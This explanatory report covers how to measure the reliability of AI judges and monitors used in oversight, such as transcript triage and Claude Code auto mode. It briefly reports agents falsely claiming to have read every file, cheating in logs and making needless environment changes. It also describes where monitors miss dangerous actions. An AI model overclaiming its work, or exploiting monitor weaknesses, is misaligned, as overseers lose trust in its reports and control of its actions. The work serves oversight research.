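# Measuring the Reliability of AI Judges Before Trusting Them for Oversight

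## What it means for an AI judge to be reliable

An AI judge is a language model that scores, classifies or compares the output or behavior of another AI system. Developers use them because AI systems now write more text and take more actions than people can check by hand. AI judges mainly grade answers, sort cases for human review, and monitor agents (models that run commands and edit files on a user's behalf) for signs of misconduct.

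In grading, the judge scores a single answer or picks the better of two. According to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), this has become the dominant way to evaluate language models.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built an open-source tool called Petri that uses a judge to sort transcripts. It has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences, and an "auditor" model acts it out in conversation with the model under test. The judge then scores the transcript on several dimensions so that people can read the most worrying transcripts first. If the judge wrongly scores a transcript as harmless, people may never read it.

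An AI judge can monitor an agent while it works. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a setting called auto mode lets a judge approve or block risky actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the judge is shown the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's commentary, because a persuasive excuse could sway the verdict. After the judge blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software normally stops the agent and asks a person. By August 2026, auto mode was the default on several subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

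### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a judgment stays the same when repeated under conditions that should not change it. Validity is the degree to which the judgment captures what its users want to know. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly reliable but not valid.

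Evaluators usually check a judge's validity by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, the answers they treat as correct. Whoever produces those labels can also make mistakes. Anthropic tested the Claude Code judge on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and the judge let 17% of them through. That figure is an error rate only to the extent that the people who objected were right, and it is based on only about nine actions that the judge let through.

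Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, describes a judge that was consistent but apparently wrong. Three AI agents planned a trip together, and Rodrigues planted a false destination in one agent's instructions. A judge compared the agents' messages with six true facts about the trip and flagged any statement that contradicted one. When the agents could read one another's messages, the share of facts the judge marked as contradicted rose from 0.289 to 0.554, and Rodrigues at first concluded that the error was spreading through the team. But the judge flagged agents for mentioning Lisbon even when they had caught the error and were pointing out that the booking record named Lisbon while the task named Barcelona.

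Three judges from three vendors then relabelled the messages. Most of the rise came back (0.20) when Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, but it disappeared (−0.02, with a confidence interval that includes zero) when Rodrigues counted only the wrong values that an agent put forward as its own. Nobody has yet checked these labels by hand. If they are correct, repeating the original judgments would never have revealed the mistake, because the fault lay in the question the judge had to answer.

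A reliable judge can be invalid, but sources disagree about whether an unreliable judge can be valid. Stanford AIMS Lab holds that it cannot, because a procedure that gives a different result every time is not measuring anything about the model. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues instead that neither a judge's stability nor its validity limits the other. Much depends on how the judge is used. A judge whose errors are random and balanced can give a sound estimate of how often a thousand agents cheat, but still be a poor guide to whether a particular agent did. Unreliability does direct damage when oversight acts on a single verdict, as it often does when deciding whether to block a command or read a transcript.

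Some kinds of consistency are evidence of validity. In *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, Lin (2026) built 880 raters by combining 11 open models with different wordings and scoring rules. Each rater scored 189 interviews for depression, and Lin compared the scores with the participants' own questionnaires. A rater's accuracy was correlated with how well its independent runs agreed (0.76), but not with how consistent its eight symptom scores were with one another (0.02). These raters judged people rather than AI systems, but the measurement problem is the same.

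The pool behind that second correlation included some very poor raters, so it mostly supports treating a low repeat-run figure as a warning. A high figure is much weaker evidence that a judge is reliable. Norman and colleagues found that one judge, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost perfectly consistent verdicts across repeat runs while strongly favouring answers in a particular position.

### Three ways to repeat a judgment

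Psychiatrists have the same problem with their diagnoses. In 2012 the planners of the field trials for DSM-5, the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, sorted reliability studies by the noise each design allows. The two main sources of noise they saw were that patients show or describe their symptoms differently on different occasions and that clinicians apply the criteria differently.

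If one clinician reviews the same recorded interview twice, blind to the earlier answer, neither differences between clinicians nor variability in the patient can affect how well the two answers agree. If two clinicians review the same recording, differences between clinicians can affect agreement, but the patient's variability still can't. If two clinicians interview the patient separately, both can affect it, as in ordinary practice. The DSM-5 trials used separate interviews, between four hours and two weeks apart, so that the illness was unlikely to have changed in between.

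The planners expected agreement to fall from one design to the next because each step adds a source of noise and removes none. The medical figures they gathered fit this expectation. On kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, a doctor rereading the same material commonly scores between 0.6 and 0.8. Two doctors looking at the same X-ray or interview more often score between 0.4 and 0.6. Studies with separate examinations are rare, but kappa for some findings of pelvic examinations ranged from 0.07 to 0.26. These figures come from different procedures, so they illustrate the argument but don't prove it.

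The designs carry over to AI judges as follows.

| Design | Psychiatric name | What happens with an AI judge | Noise that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat-run agreement | Intra-rater reliability | The same model, prompt and settings judge the same text again | Sampling of the output; serving hardware |
| Inter-rater agreement | Inter-rater reliability | A different model, or the same model with a different prompt, judges the same text | All of the above, plus prompt wording and choice of judge model |
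| Full retest | Test-retest reliability | Someone runs the judged system afresh, and a second judge assesses the new evidence independently | All of the above, plus the behaviour of the judged system and the way the auditor probes it |

This order is expected only when everything else is equal. A judge sampled with a lot of randomness could easily disagree with itself more often than two different judges sampled with none disagree with each other.

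Psychiatrists rarely measure intra-rater reliability, because it is hard to keep a clinician blind to a diagnosis they have already made from the same interview. But a language model normally starts each call with no memory of the last one, so a blind repeat needs only another call. Software that caches responses can still return the earlier verdict instead of a new one. Norman and colleagues switched off caching before they ran their repeats.

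### Where an AI judge's noise comes from

Sampling is the most obvious source of inconsistent verdicts. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and draws one, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In earlier studies that Norman and colleagues review, judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

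*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured this noise in its own judge. The researchers had asked agents to review collections of files, and the judge decided whether an agent that had skipped some files admitted it, kept quiet about it, or falsely claimed to have read everything. They collected eight verdicts on each of 774 such runs, giving the judge identical input each time, and the verdicts were unanimous for 91.1% of the runs.

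The servers that run a model add noise to its output even at temperature 0. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load, which is enough to change the output. Larger changes to how a model is run have a larger effect. When Lin ran one model as a compressed file on different software, with the question and the interviews unchanged, a median of 21% of the screening decisions changed.

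Someone who rents a judge over the internet may not learn of such a change. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) addresses this by recording the model version and audit date, and by counting changed verdicts as meaningful only to the extent that they exceed the judge's rerun noise.

A reliable judge should also give the same answer when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. When Lin reversed the answer letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people a model flagged moved by a median of 21 percentage points. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked models whether a fixed computer check could settle a given rule or whether the rule needed judgment. After a rewording that kept the meaning, Claude Opus changed its label on 33% of the borderline rules, compared with 5% of the clear ones. Other models and rewordings gave different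 rates, but every model Rhodes tested became unstable under at least one kind of rewording.

The choice of judge model can affect scores more than differences between the people being assessed. In Lin's data, it accounted for 30.0% of the variation in depression scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed accounted for 10.5%. Agreement between models doesn't guarantee that they are right, either. Rhodes found that four models tended to err in the same direction on one set of rules for a working agent. Of the rules that all four called checkable by a fixed procedure, 17% were not, according to the study's reference labels, which a language model had assigned.

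### What AI papers call test-retest

Papers on AI judges often report a "test-retest reliability", which is usually high. In most cases it is repeat-run agreement, the easiest of the designs to do well on. Norman and colleagues define the term as a judge's agreement with itself when it evaluates the same items again. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) uses it for three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same items at temperature 0, which had an intraclass correlation of 0.977 (the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the cases). The same paper reports agreement between two different judges of 0.627 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected scale. The two coefficients are not interchangeable, but a reader who saw only the 0.977 would greatly overestimate how reliable the scores are.

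The label "test-retest" is defensible in general statistics, where it can mean any repeat of the same test. It becomes misleading when someone compares the AI figure with a psychiatric one, because the latter comes from a second interview. *Rating Roulette* (2025) uses the stricter term, intra-rater reliability, for repeated runs of one judge.

"Reliability" can also have a broader meaning. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy as one component of a judge's reliability, along with resistance to bias and two other properties. By that definition, a judge that is consistent but wrong would be partly unreliable. Using separate words for consistency and accuracy makes it easier to see which problem a judge has.

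### Judging a transcript and judging a system

How much repetition a verdict needs depends on what it is about. When a judge decides whether one transcript shows an agent tampering with its score, the evidence is fixed, and running the agent again would add nothing to it. The right measures for such a verdict are the judge's agreement with itself across repeat runs and inter-rater agreement.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) used the inter-rater design on an auditor that reads agents' logs and returns "Clean" or "Compromised". Auditors from three model families reread 40 logs and agreed that every one was clean, so that result alone could not show whether they would agree about cheating. When given five more logs with known cheating, all three auditors flagged every one.

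"This model deceives its users" is a different sort of claim because it concerns how a system tends to behave, and any one transcript is only a sample of that behaviour. In the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 behaved differently across runs of the same task with the same 100 files. One run opened 78 files and claimed to have read them all, another opened 85 and said which parts it had only skimmed, and another opened all 100. The researchers chose these runs as clear illustrations, so they show the range of behaviour but not how common each kind is. Even if a judge classified each run correctly every time, an evaluator who saw only one run could draw the wrong conclusion about the model. The researchers therefore ran most models 20 times on every task.

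A claim about a system calls for a full retest. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much the fresh evidence matters. Its tool, SimpleAudit, works much like Petri. An auditor model questions the target, and a judge grades the conversation to produce a safety score from 0 to 100. For models with their safety training intact, the score from a single audit typically differed by 8.3 points from the average of ten audits. The average of nine audits differed by 0.9 points, partly because those nine were among the ten.

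A retest in the psychiatric sense would change the auditor as well as the judge, because the auditor, like an interviewing clinician, decides what to ask and so what evidence exists. Repeating the audit with the same auditor misses this source of variation. Gautam and colleagues varied the target, the auditor and the judge, and estimated how strongly each affected the scores. The target had the largest effect (0.52), but the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also mattered. Each figure measures one factor against the unexplained variation, so the figures need not add up to one. When the researchers added a stronger model as auditor and judge, the auditor's figure rose to 0.39.

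A test of a judge's consistency would also need the AI system being judged to stay the same between evaluations, which means using the same model version from the same provider. Smyth and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash through two hosting companies, and its reviews missed 61% of the planted defects on one and 42% on the other. Two audits that used different hosts could therefore disagree for that reason alone, even if nothing was wrong with the judging.

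## Measuring agreement with percentages, kappa and alpha

The simplest way to compare two sets of verdicts is to calculate the percentage of cases on which they agree. This figure is easy to understand, but it can be high even when the two sets are unrelated.

The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example with three observers who answer yes or no about the same 100 cases. Observers A and B each say yes to 20 cases, with 10 in common, so they agree on 80 of the 100. Observer C says no every time and also agrees with A on 80. The percentages are identical, but only B's answers help predict A's.

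Percent agreement can make an AI judge look more reliable than it is when one label is much more common than the other, because most verdicts would match by chance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges rate a chatbot's answers to questions in areas such as finance, in English and in translation into five other languages. Across the six languages, Command-A's safety verdicts matched 98.7% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's matched 80.0% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, reverses the order, with 0.09 for Command-A and 0.58 for Haiku. Command-A's alpha is low because it gave almost every answer the same label, so its verdicts would have matched about 98.5% of the time even if it had given the rare label to the same number of answers chosen at random.

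### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a coefficient that subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement. The University of York calculates it for 94 schoolchildren who answered the question "Have you ever smoked a cigarette?" both on a questionnaire and in an interview.

| | Interview: yes | Interview: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire: yes | 61 | 2 | 63 |
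| Questionnaire: no | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Total | 67 | 27 | 94 |

The two answers matched for 61 + 25 = 86 children, so the observed agreement is 86/94 = 0.915. Now suppose that the totals stayed the same but the two sets of answers were unrelated. A child would say yes both times with probability (63/94) × (67/94) = 0.4777, and no both times with probability (31/94) × (27/94) = 0.0947. Together these make a chance agreement of 0.572. Kappa is then

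κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.915 − 0.572) / (1 − 0.572) = 0.80.

The top of the fraction is the agreement beyond chance, and the bottom is the most agreement beyond chance that was possible. Kappa is negative when two raters agree less often than they would by chance. Observers A and B have a kappa of about 0.38, and A and C have a kappa of 0.

When a paper reports both raw agreement and kappa, readers can check the results by solving the kappa formula for chance agreement. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of their 21 judges on one benchmark, matched the reference labels 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute such gaps to balanced labels, but these two figures imply a chance agreement of 0.69. Balanced labels would give 0.50 with two options or 0.33 with three, so one label must have been much more common than the rest.

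### Ordered scores

Plain kappa counts every disagreement as equally serious. That makes little sense when a judge grades harm from 1 to 10, since 7 against 8 is a much smaller disagreement than 1 against 10. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected by chance. A three-grade disagreement counts three times as much as a one-grade disagreement with linear weights, and nine times as much with quadratic weights.

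The choice of weights can change kappa a lot. In another of the University of York examples, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before seeing the data and state which they used, so that they can't pick the weights that give the highest result.

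Weights don't have to follow the order of the categories. In *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa*, Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt (1969) worked through 200 invented cases in three categories. They gave no credit for one kind of confusion and two-thirds credit for another, and kappa rose from 0.429 to 0.508. Someone testing a monitor could treat mistaking sabotage for normal work as worse than mistaking it for carelessness.

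Merging grades also changes kappa: for the 366 patients, combining poor with fair and good with excellent raises plain kappa from 0.13 to 0.31, because disagreements within each merged pair no longer count. But turning a continuous score into a yes-or-no verdict loses information. *Ramifications of a Population Model for κ as a Coefficient of Reliability* (Kraemer, 1979) showed that a score with a reliability of 0.70 yields a kappa of at most 0.49 after such a cut, even with the best threshold. An evaluator who acts on a threshold therefore needs to measure the reliability of the resulting verdicts, not of the judge's scores.

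### Several raters and missing verdicts

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, and in 1971 Joseph Fleiss extended the idea to larger groups. His method measures observed agreement by finding the share of rater pairs that agree on each case and averaging it over all cases. It estimates chance agreement by squaring each label's overall share and adding the squares. When ten analysts labeled 40 remarks from family discussions as "adult", "parent" or "child", Fleiss's kappa was 0.43.

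Fleiss's kappa pools everyone's labels, so it doesn't matter which rater gave which verdict. That suits repeat runs of one AI judge, which are interchangeable. Cohen's kappa suits two identifiable raters, such as an AI judge and a human expert, who may differ in how readily they flag cases. For two raters, Fleiss's kappa is the same as Scott's pi, also called the intraclass kappa, which equals Cohen's kappa when both raters flag the same share of cases.

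Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

*Rating Roulette* adopted alpha because alpha allows missing verdicts and different numbers of raters per case, and its distance measure can be adapted to unordered labels, ranks or numbers. Alpha is the natural choice when some of a judge's calls fail or each annotator sees only part of the material. With two raters, unordered labels and no missing verdicts, it is almost the same as Scott's pi, so it shares most of kappa's strengths and weaknesses. For numerical scores, researchers also use the intraclass correlation.

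Alpha is undefined when every verdict is the same, because the expected disagreement is then zero. This happened in the experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, where GPT-4o Mini gave the same safety verdict on all the finance-type questions in every language, so its agreement across languages was 100%. Nobody can tell from such data whether the judge would recognise an unsafe answer consistently.

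A high alpha also doesn't show that a judge has good instructions. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 5. When the prompt included a scoring guide and a reference answer, alpha was 0.908 and the correlation with human scores was 0.666. When it included neither, alpha fell only slightly, to 0.896, but the correlation fell to 0.487.

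### Cut-offs

In 1977 Landis and Koch labelled kappas of 0 to 0.20 "slight" agreement, 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. Fleiss called kappas below 0.40 "poor", those from 0.40 to 0.75 "fair to good" and those above 0.75 "excellent". The DSM-5 planners hoped for kappas of 0.4 to 0.6 and were willing to accept 0.2 to 0.4. A kappa of 0.3 is therefore "fair" on Landis and Koch's scale, "poor" on Fleiss's and acceptable by the DSM-5 planners' standard.

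These labels are conventions with no experiment behind them, but papers on AI judges still use them. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) compared AI judges with a human consensus on how chatbots respond to users who show signs of psychosis. It describes Gemini's kappa of 0.75 as "substantial" and Kimi's 0.56 as "moderate". Both would be "fair to good" on Fleiss's scale. A clinic could not tell from either label how many dangerous replies a judge would miss. Kimi's kappa was also only 0.34 on one of the seven criteria.

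### What one verdict predicts about the next

Kraemer, who later helped plan the DSM-5 trials, found a more informative way to interpret kappa. Suppose each case has its own probability of getting a positive verdict on any one reading. This probability is near 1 for a clear positive, near 0 for a clear negative, and in between for a borderline case. Kappa is the variance of these probabilities divided by P(1 − P), where P is their average. Since P(1 − P) is the largest variance possible with that average, kappa measures how well the readings separate one case from another.

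The chance that two independent readings are both positive is the average of the squared probabilities, which works out at P² + κP(1 − P). Dividing by P, the chance that the first reading is positive, gives the chance of a second positive verdict:

- after a first positive verdict: κ + P(1 − κ)
- after a first negative verdict: P(1 − κ)

The difference between the two is kappa itself.

The DSM-5 planners applied this to a disorder with a prevalence of 0.05 and a kappa of 0.2. If the first clinician makes the diagnosis, the chance that the second does too is 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 24%. If the first clinician does not, the chance is 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. The first diagnosis makes the second six times as likely, which is part of why the planners would accept such a low kappa for a rare disorder. With a prevalence of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.5, the chances are 75% and 25%, a ratio of only three. Still, a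 second clinician would not confirm about three in four diagnoses of the rare disorder.

The planners call P the prevalence, but in Kraemer's derivation P is the share of cases that get a positive verdict. With an imperfect judge, that share can be far from the share of cases that truly have the property.

### Why kappa falls when true cases are rare

Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, so that it flags 90% of true cases and 1% of the rest. It reads every transcript twice, and its errors on the two readings are independent. From here on, let P be the true prevalence and q the share of transcripts flagged:

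q = P × sensitivity + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity).

The two readings both flag a transcript with probability P × sensitivity² + (1 − P) × (1 − specificity)². If they were unrelated, that probability would be q². Subtracting q² leaves an excess over chance of P(1 − P)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)². The readings leave a transcript unflagged together more often than chance by exactly the same amount, so the top of the kappa fraction is twice this excess. The bottom is 1 − q² − (1 − q)², which equals 2q(1 − q). The twos cancel:

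κ = P(1 − P)(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² / q(1 − q).

The last column below comes from Kraemer's formula, where q is the share of positive verdicts. At 50% prevalence, q is 0.455 and kappa is 0.25 × 0.89² / (0.455 × 0.545) = 0.80. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, q is 0.01089 and kappa is 0.000999 × 0.89² / (0.01089 × 0.98911) = 0.07.

| True prevalence | Share flagged | Raw agreement | Kappa | Chance that a second reading repeats a flag |
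|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% | 90% | 0.80 | 89% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 96% | 0.80 | 82% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 98% | 0.42 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 98% | 0.07 | 8% |

The judge is equally accurate in every row. As true cases become rarer, raw agreement rises because the two readings agree on more harmless transcripts, but kappa falls sharply. Among 10,000 transcripts with 10 true cases, each reading flags about 109, of which 9 are true cases and 100 are false alarms. The false alarms are independent and rarely fall on the same transcript, so the two readings share only about 9 flags.

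Both assumptions behind this calculation can fail. *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement* (Uebersax, 1987) points out that errors are not independent when some cases are harder than others. If every true case has a 0.7 chance of being spotted, two raters both spot it 49% of the time. If half the true cases have a 0.5 chance and half have a 0.9 chance, the average is still 0.7, but both raters spot a case 53% of the time. An AI judge that misreads the same transcript in the same way on every run is an extreme example. If the judge in the last row repeated all its errors exactly, its kappa would be 1, but still only 8% of its flags would be correct.

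Sensitivity and specificity may also change with prevalence. *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement* (Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern, 1996) compared diagnoses of drug dependence under the third and fourth editions of the DSM, using interviews with 370 substance users. For opiates, kappa was 0.90 in the full sample, where about one person in six was dependent, and 0.73 among people with at least one symptom, most of whom were dependent. Specificity was higher in the full sample, which the researchers expected because broad samples contain more plainly unaffected people.

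That study compared two definitions rather than two readings, and none of its conditions was as rare as 1 in 1,000. But ordinary AI transcripts may also be mostly easy to clear. If that raised the judge's specificity from 0.99 to 0.999, its kappa at 1 in 1,000 would be 0.43 instead of 0.07. An evaluator can't predict a monitor's kappa from a test set without knowing the monitor's specificity on ordinary transcripts.

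### The dispute over kappa

Statisticians have argued for decades about whether this dependence on prevalence is a defect. In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described two paradoxes, which *Paradoxical Behaviors of Cohen's Kappa* examines for tables with two labels and two raters. One is that kappa can be low even when agreement is high. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real example. Two examiners gave the same yes-or-no rating to 53 of 60 eyes (88%), agreeing on yes 52 times and on no once, and kappa was 0.18. Artificially rebalancing the agreements to 27 on yes and 26 on no, with the total unchanged, raised kappa to 0.77.

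The other paradox is that, for the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when raters differ more in how often they say yes. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 cases. If the first says yes 60 times and the second 70 times, chance agreement is 0.54 and kappa is 0.13. If the second says yes only 30 times and they still agree on 60 cases, chance agreement drops to 0.46 and kappa doubles to 0.26.

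One remedy is the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. With two labels, it sets chance agreement to one half, so it equals twice the raw agreement minus 1. The examiners' PABAK is 0.77 however their ratings are split between the two labels. But PABAK adds no information to the raw agreement.

*Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced Gwet's AC1 as an alternative to kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains Gwet's argument that kappa calculates chance agreement badly. AC1 keeps the structure of kappa's formula but, for two labels, sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of yes verdicts. This value cannot exceed one half, and it shrinks as one label comes to dominate. For the judge in the prevalence example, AC1 is 0.80 when half the transcripts are true cases and 0.98 when 1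 in 1,000 is.

AC1 is stable, but it has a serious drawback when the events of interest are rare. If two judges each flag 1% of transcripts at random, they agree 98% of the time, their kappa is 0, and their AC1 is 0.98. AC1 therefore gives them the same score as a judge that catches 90% of true cases. The Landis and Koch labels should not be applied to AC1, because its scale is different.

Defenders of kappa reply that the low figure is correct. Kraemer considered a test with sensitivity and specificity both at 0.95, better than almost any in medicine at the time. At a prevalence of 5%, its kappa is 0.448. She attributed the low value to the rarity of the condition rather than to error, and suggested that it might be close to the best achievable in such a population. A reliability coefficient measures how well the readings distinguish between cases, and when nearly all the cases are alike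 there are few differences to detect. On this view, a low kappa need not mean that the judge is poor, but it does mean that a single flag is weak evidence. Kraemer advised collecting several independent observations of each case.

Uebersax raised a deeper objection that applies at any prevalence. Kappa's chance term describes raters who guess on every case, so once it is clear that they are not guessing, the distance from that baseline has no obvious meaning. Different ways of making decisions can produce the same kappa, and a useful procedure can have a low one. With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.80 and independent errors, kappa ranges from 0.17 to 0.36 depending on prevalence, and a researcher who trusted the usual labels for kappa values might reject the procedure. Uebersax accepted that kappa can show that agreement exceeds chance, but considered this a minor achievement.

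Uebersax is right that kappa can't be interpreted alone. Kraemer's reply also seems right for oversight, where the purpose is usually to find rare misconduct. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, for example, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge read the logs of coding agents and flag needless changes to the computing environment. For one agent running GPT-5, the judge flagged such changes in only 0.17% of code-writing tasks. When flags are this rare, two raters can agree on nearly every case and still have a kappa below zero. Suppose one rater flags one case in a hundred, the other flags two, and no case gets both flags. Raw agreement is then 97% and kappa is about −0.01. The low kappa reflects a real failure, even if it is called a paradox, because the raters have not agreed on a single violation.

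*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and uses raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 instead. The study of chatbots and psychosis prefers kappa, on the grounds that it is robust to unbalanced labels. Kappa gives no credit to a judge that always chooses the most common answer, but its value still depends on how balanced the labels are.

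*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846 for the same human verdicts on whether answers were complete. The annotators said yes only 11.8% of the time. By Kraemer's formula, a second annotator says yes 48% of the time when the first says yes, and 7% of the time when the first says no. The high AC1 comes mostly from annotators agreeing that answers were not complete.

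*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts. Positive agreement is twice the number of cases that both raters flag, divided by the total number of flags from both. For these annotators, positive agreement is about 48% and negative agreement is 93%. When two raters flag equal shares of cases, positive agreement is algebraically the same as Kraemer's chance of a second positive verdict. Critics and defenders of kappa therefore arrive at the same number, which is easier to understand than any of the coefficients.

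### What to report

A study should print the full table of counts, because a reader can't reconstruct it from a coefficient alone. For two labels the table has four numbers, and a reader can use them to calculate raw agreement, kappa, AC1, PABAK, and positive and negative agreement. The table also shows whether one rater flags far more items than the other, which may not be clear from kappa.

The reader also needs to know how common true cases were in the sample and how common they are likely to be in use. Evaluators often add examples of misconduct so that there is something to find, which is sensible but usually raises kappa. The judge in the prevalence example would score 0.80 on a balanced test set and 0.07 in a deployment where 1 transcript in 1,000 is a true case. If the study also reports sensitivity and specificity, the reader can use the formula to estimate kappa at another prevalence,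 provided that those two figures stay about the same on ordinary traffic.

Every coefficient needs a confidence interval. The kappa of 0.801 for the schoolchildren has a 95% interval of 0.67 to 0.93. Fleiss and colleagues showed that Cohen's original formulas for the standard error were wrong and usually made intervals too wide. With their correction, the kappa of 0.429 from 200 cases has an interval of about 0.32 to 0.53, which still runs from "fair" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* warns that the variance formula commonly used for several raters, including in popular software, is not valid for confidence intervals, and offers a replacement.

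When flags are rare, the total number of transcripts is a poor guide to how precise the kappa estimate is. A thousand transcripts at the lowest prevalence in the table would contain about one that both readings flag, and adding or removing one such transcript would change kappa drastically. Running the judge repeatedly on the same transcripts doesn't fix this. Ten verdicts on each of 50 transcripts still cover only 50 transcripts, so a confidence interval that treats them as 500 separate cases will be far too narrow.

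## Sources of variation and the limits of reliability coefficients

Kappa and alpha measure how much judges disagree, but they don't show why. One judge may be harsher than another on every case, the two may rank the cases differently, or each may give a slightly different score on every run. An evaluator who wants to reduce the disagreement needs to know which of these is happening, because correcting for a harsh judge does not reduce random noise.

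### The intraclass correlation

For numerical scores, the usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in the first half of the twentieth century. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, give its general form:

ICC = variance of interest / (variance of interest + unwanted variance).

For an AI judge, the variance of interest usually comes from real differences between the cases. If the unwanted variance is just as large, the ICC is 0.5.

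An evaluator can estimate both variances from repeated scores. Suppose a judge scores every case three times. The three scores for a case have an average variance of 0.6, which is noise, and the cases' mean scores have a variance of 4.2. A mean of three scores contains a third of the noise variance, so the variance between cases is 4.2 − 0.6/3 = 4.0. The ICC is 4.0/4.6 = 0.87.

An evaluator using several judges also has to decide whether to count a constant difference between them as error. Suppose one judge scores three answers 2, 5 and 8, and another scores them 4, 7 and 10. The judges order and space the answers identically, so the ICC for consistency is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement also counts the two-point gap as error. The answers have a variance of 9 and the judges' means have a variance of 2, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 9/(9 + 2), or about 0.82.

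Consistency between judges is enough for choosing the ten most worrying transcripts. Absolute agreement matters when a fixed score triggers an action, because a harsher judge would then block more commands. Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating coefficients for both, since a consistency coefficient well above the absolute agreement coefficient shows a systematic difference between raters.

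### Splitting the variance by source

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, extends this idea to several sources of error at once. A "facet" is a condition of judging that the evaluator could reasonably have chosen differently, such as the model or the prompt wording. The evaluator varies the facets, estimates how much variance comes from each, and calculates how reliable the scores would be with more judges or more runs.

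Suppose several AI judges each score the same cases several times, and the variances come out as follows.

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4 | Some cases really do deserve higher scores |
| Case-by-judge | 1 | Judges differ about which cases deserve higher scores |
| Judge | 0.5 | Some judges score everything higher |
| Run | 0.5 | The same judge scores the same case differently each time |

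Two runs of one judge share its overall harshness and its tendency to score particular cases higher or lower than other judges do. The harshness is constant, so it doesn't affect the correlation, but the case-specific tendencies make the two runs' scores more alike. The case-by-judge variance therefore counts as agreement, and only the run variance counts as error. When two different judges score the cases, every row except the first counts as error.

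| Design | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of one judge, correlation | (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 0.5) | 0.91 |
| One run from each of two judges, absolute agreement | 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5) | 0.67 |
| Five runs of one judge, averaged, against the same from another judge | 4 / (4 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5/5) | 0.71 |
| One run from each of five judges, averaged, against five other judges | 4 / (4 + 1/5 + 0.5/5 + 0.5/5) | 0.91 |

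Averaging five runs of one judge barely helps, because it reduces only the run variance. Even unlimited runs would raise the coefficient only to 4/5.5 = 0.73. Using five judges takes the same number of calls and reduces all the errors. The table's 0.91 for one judge measures how well that judge would agree with itself, whereas the 0.91 for the panel measures how well it would agree with another panel.

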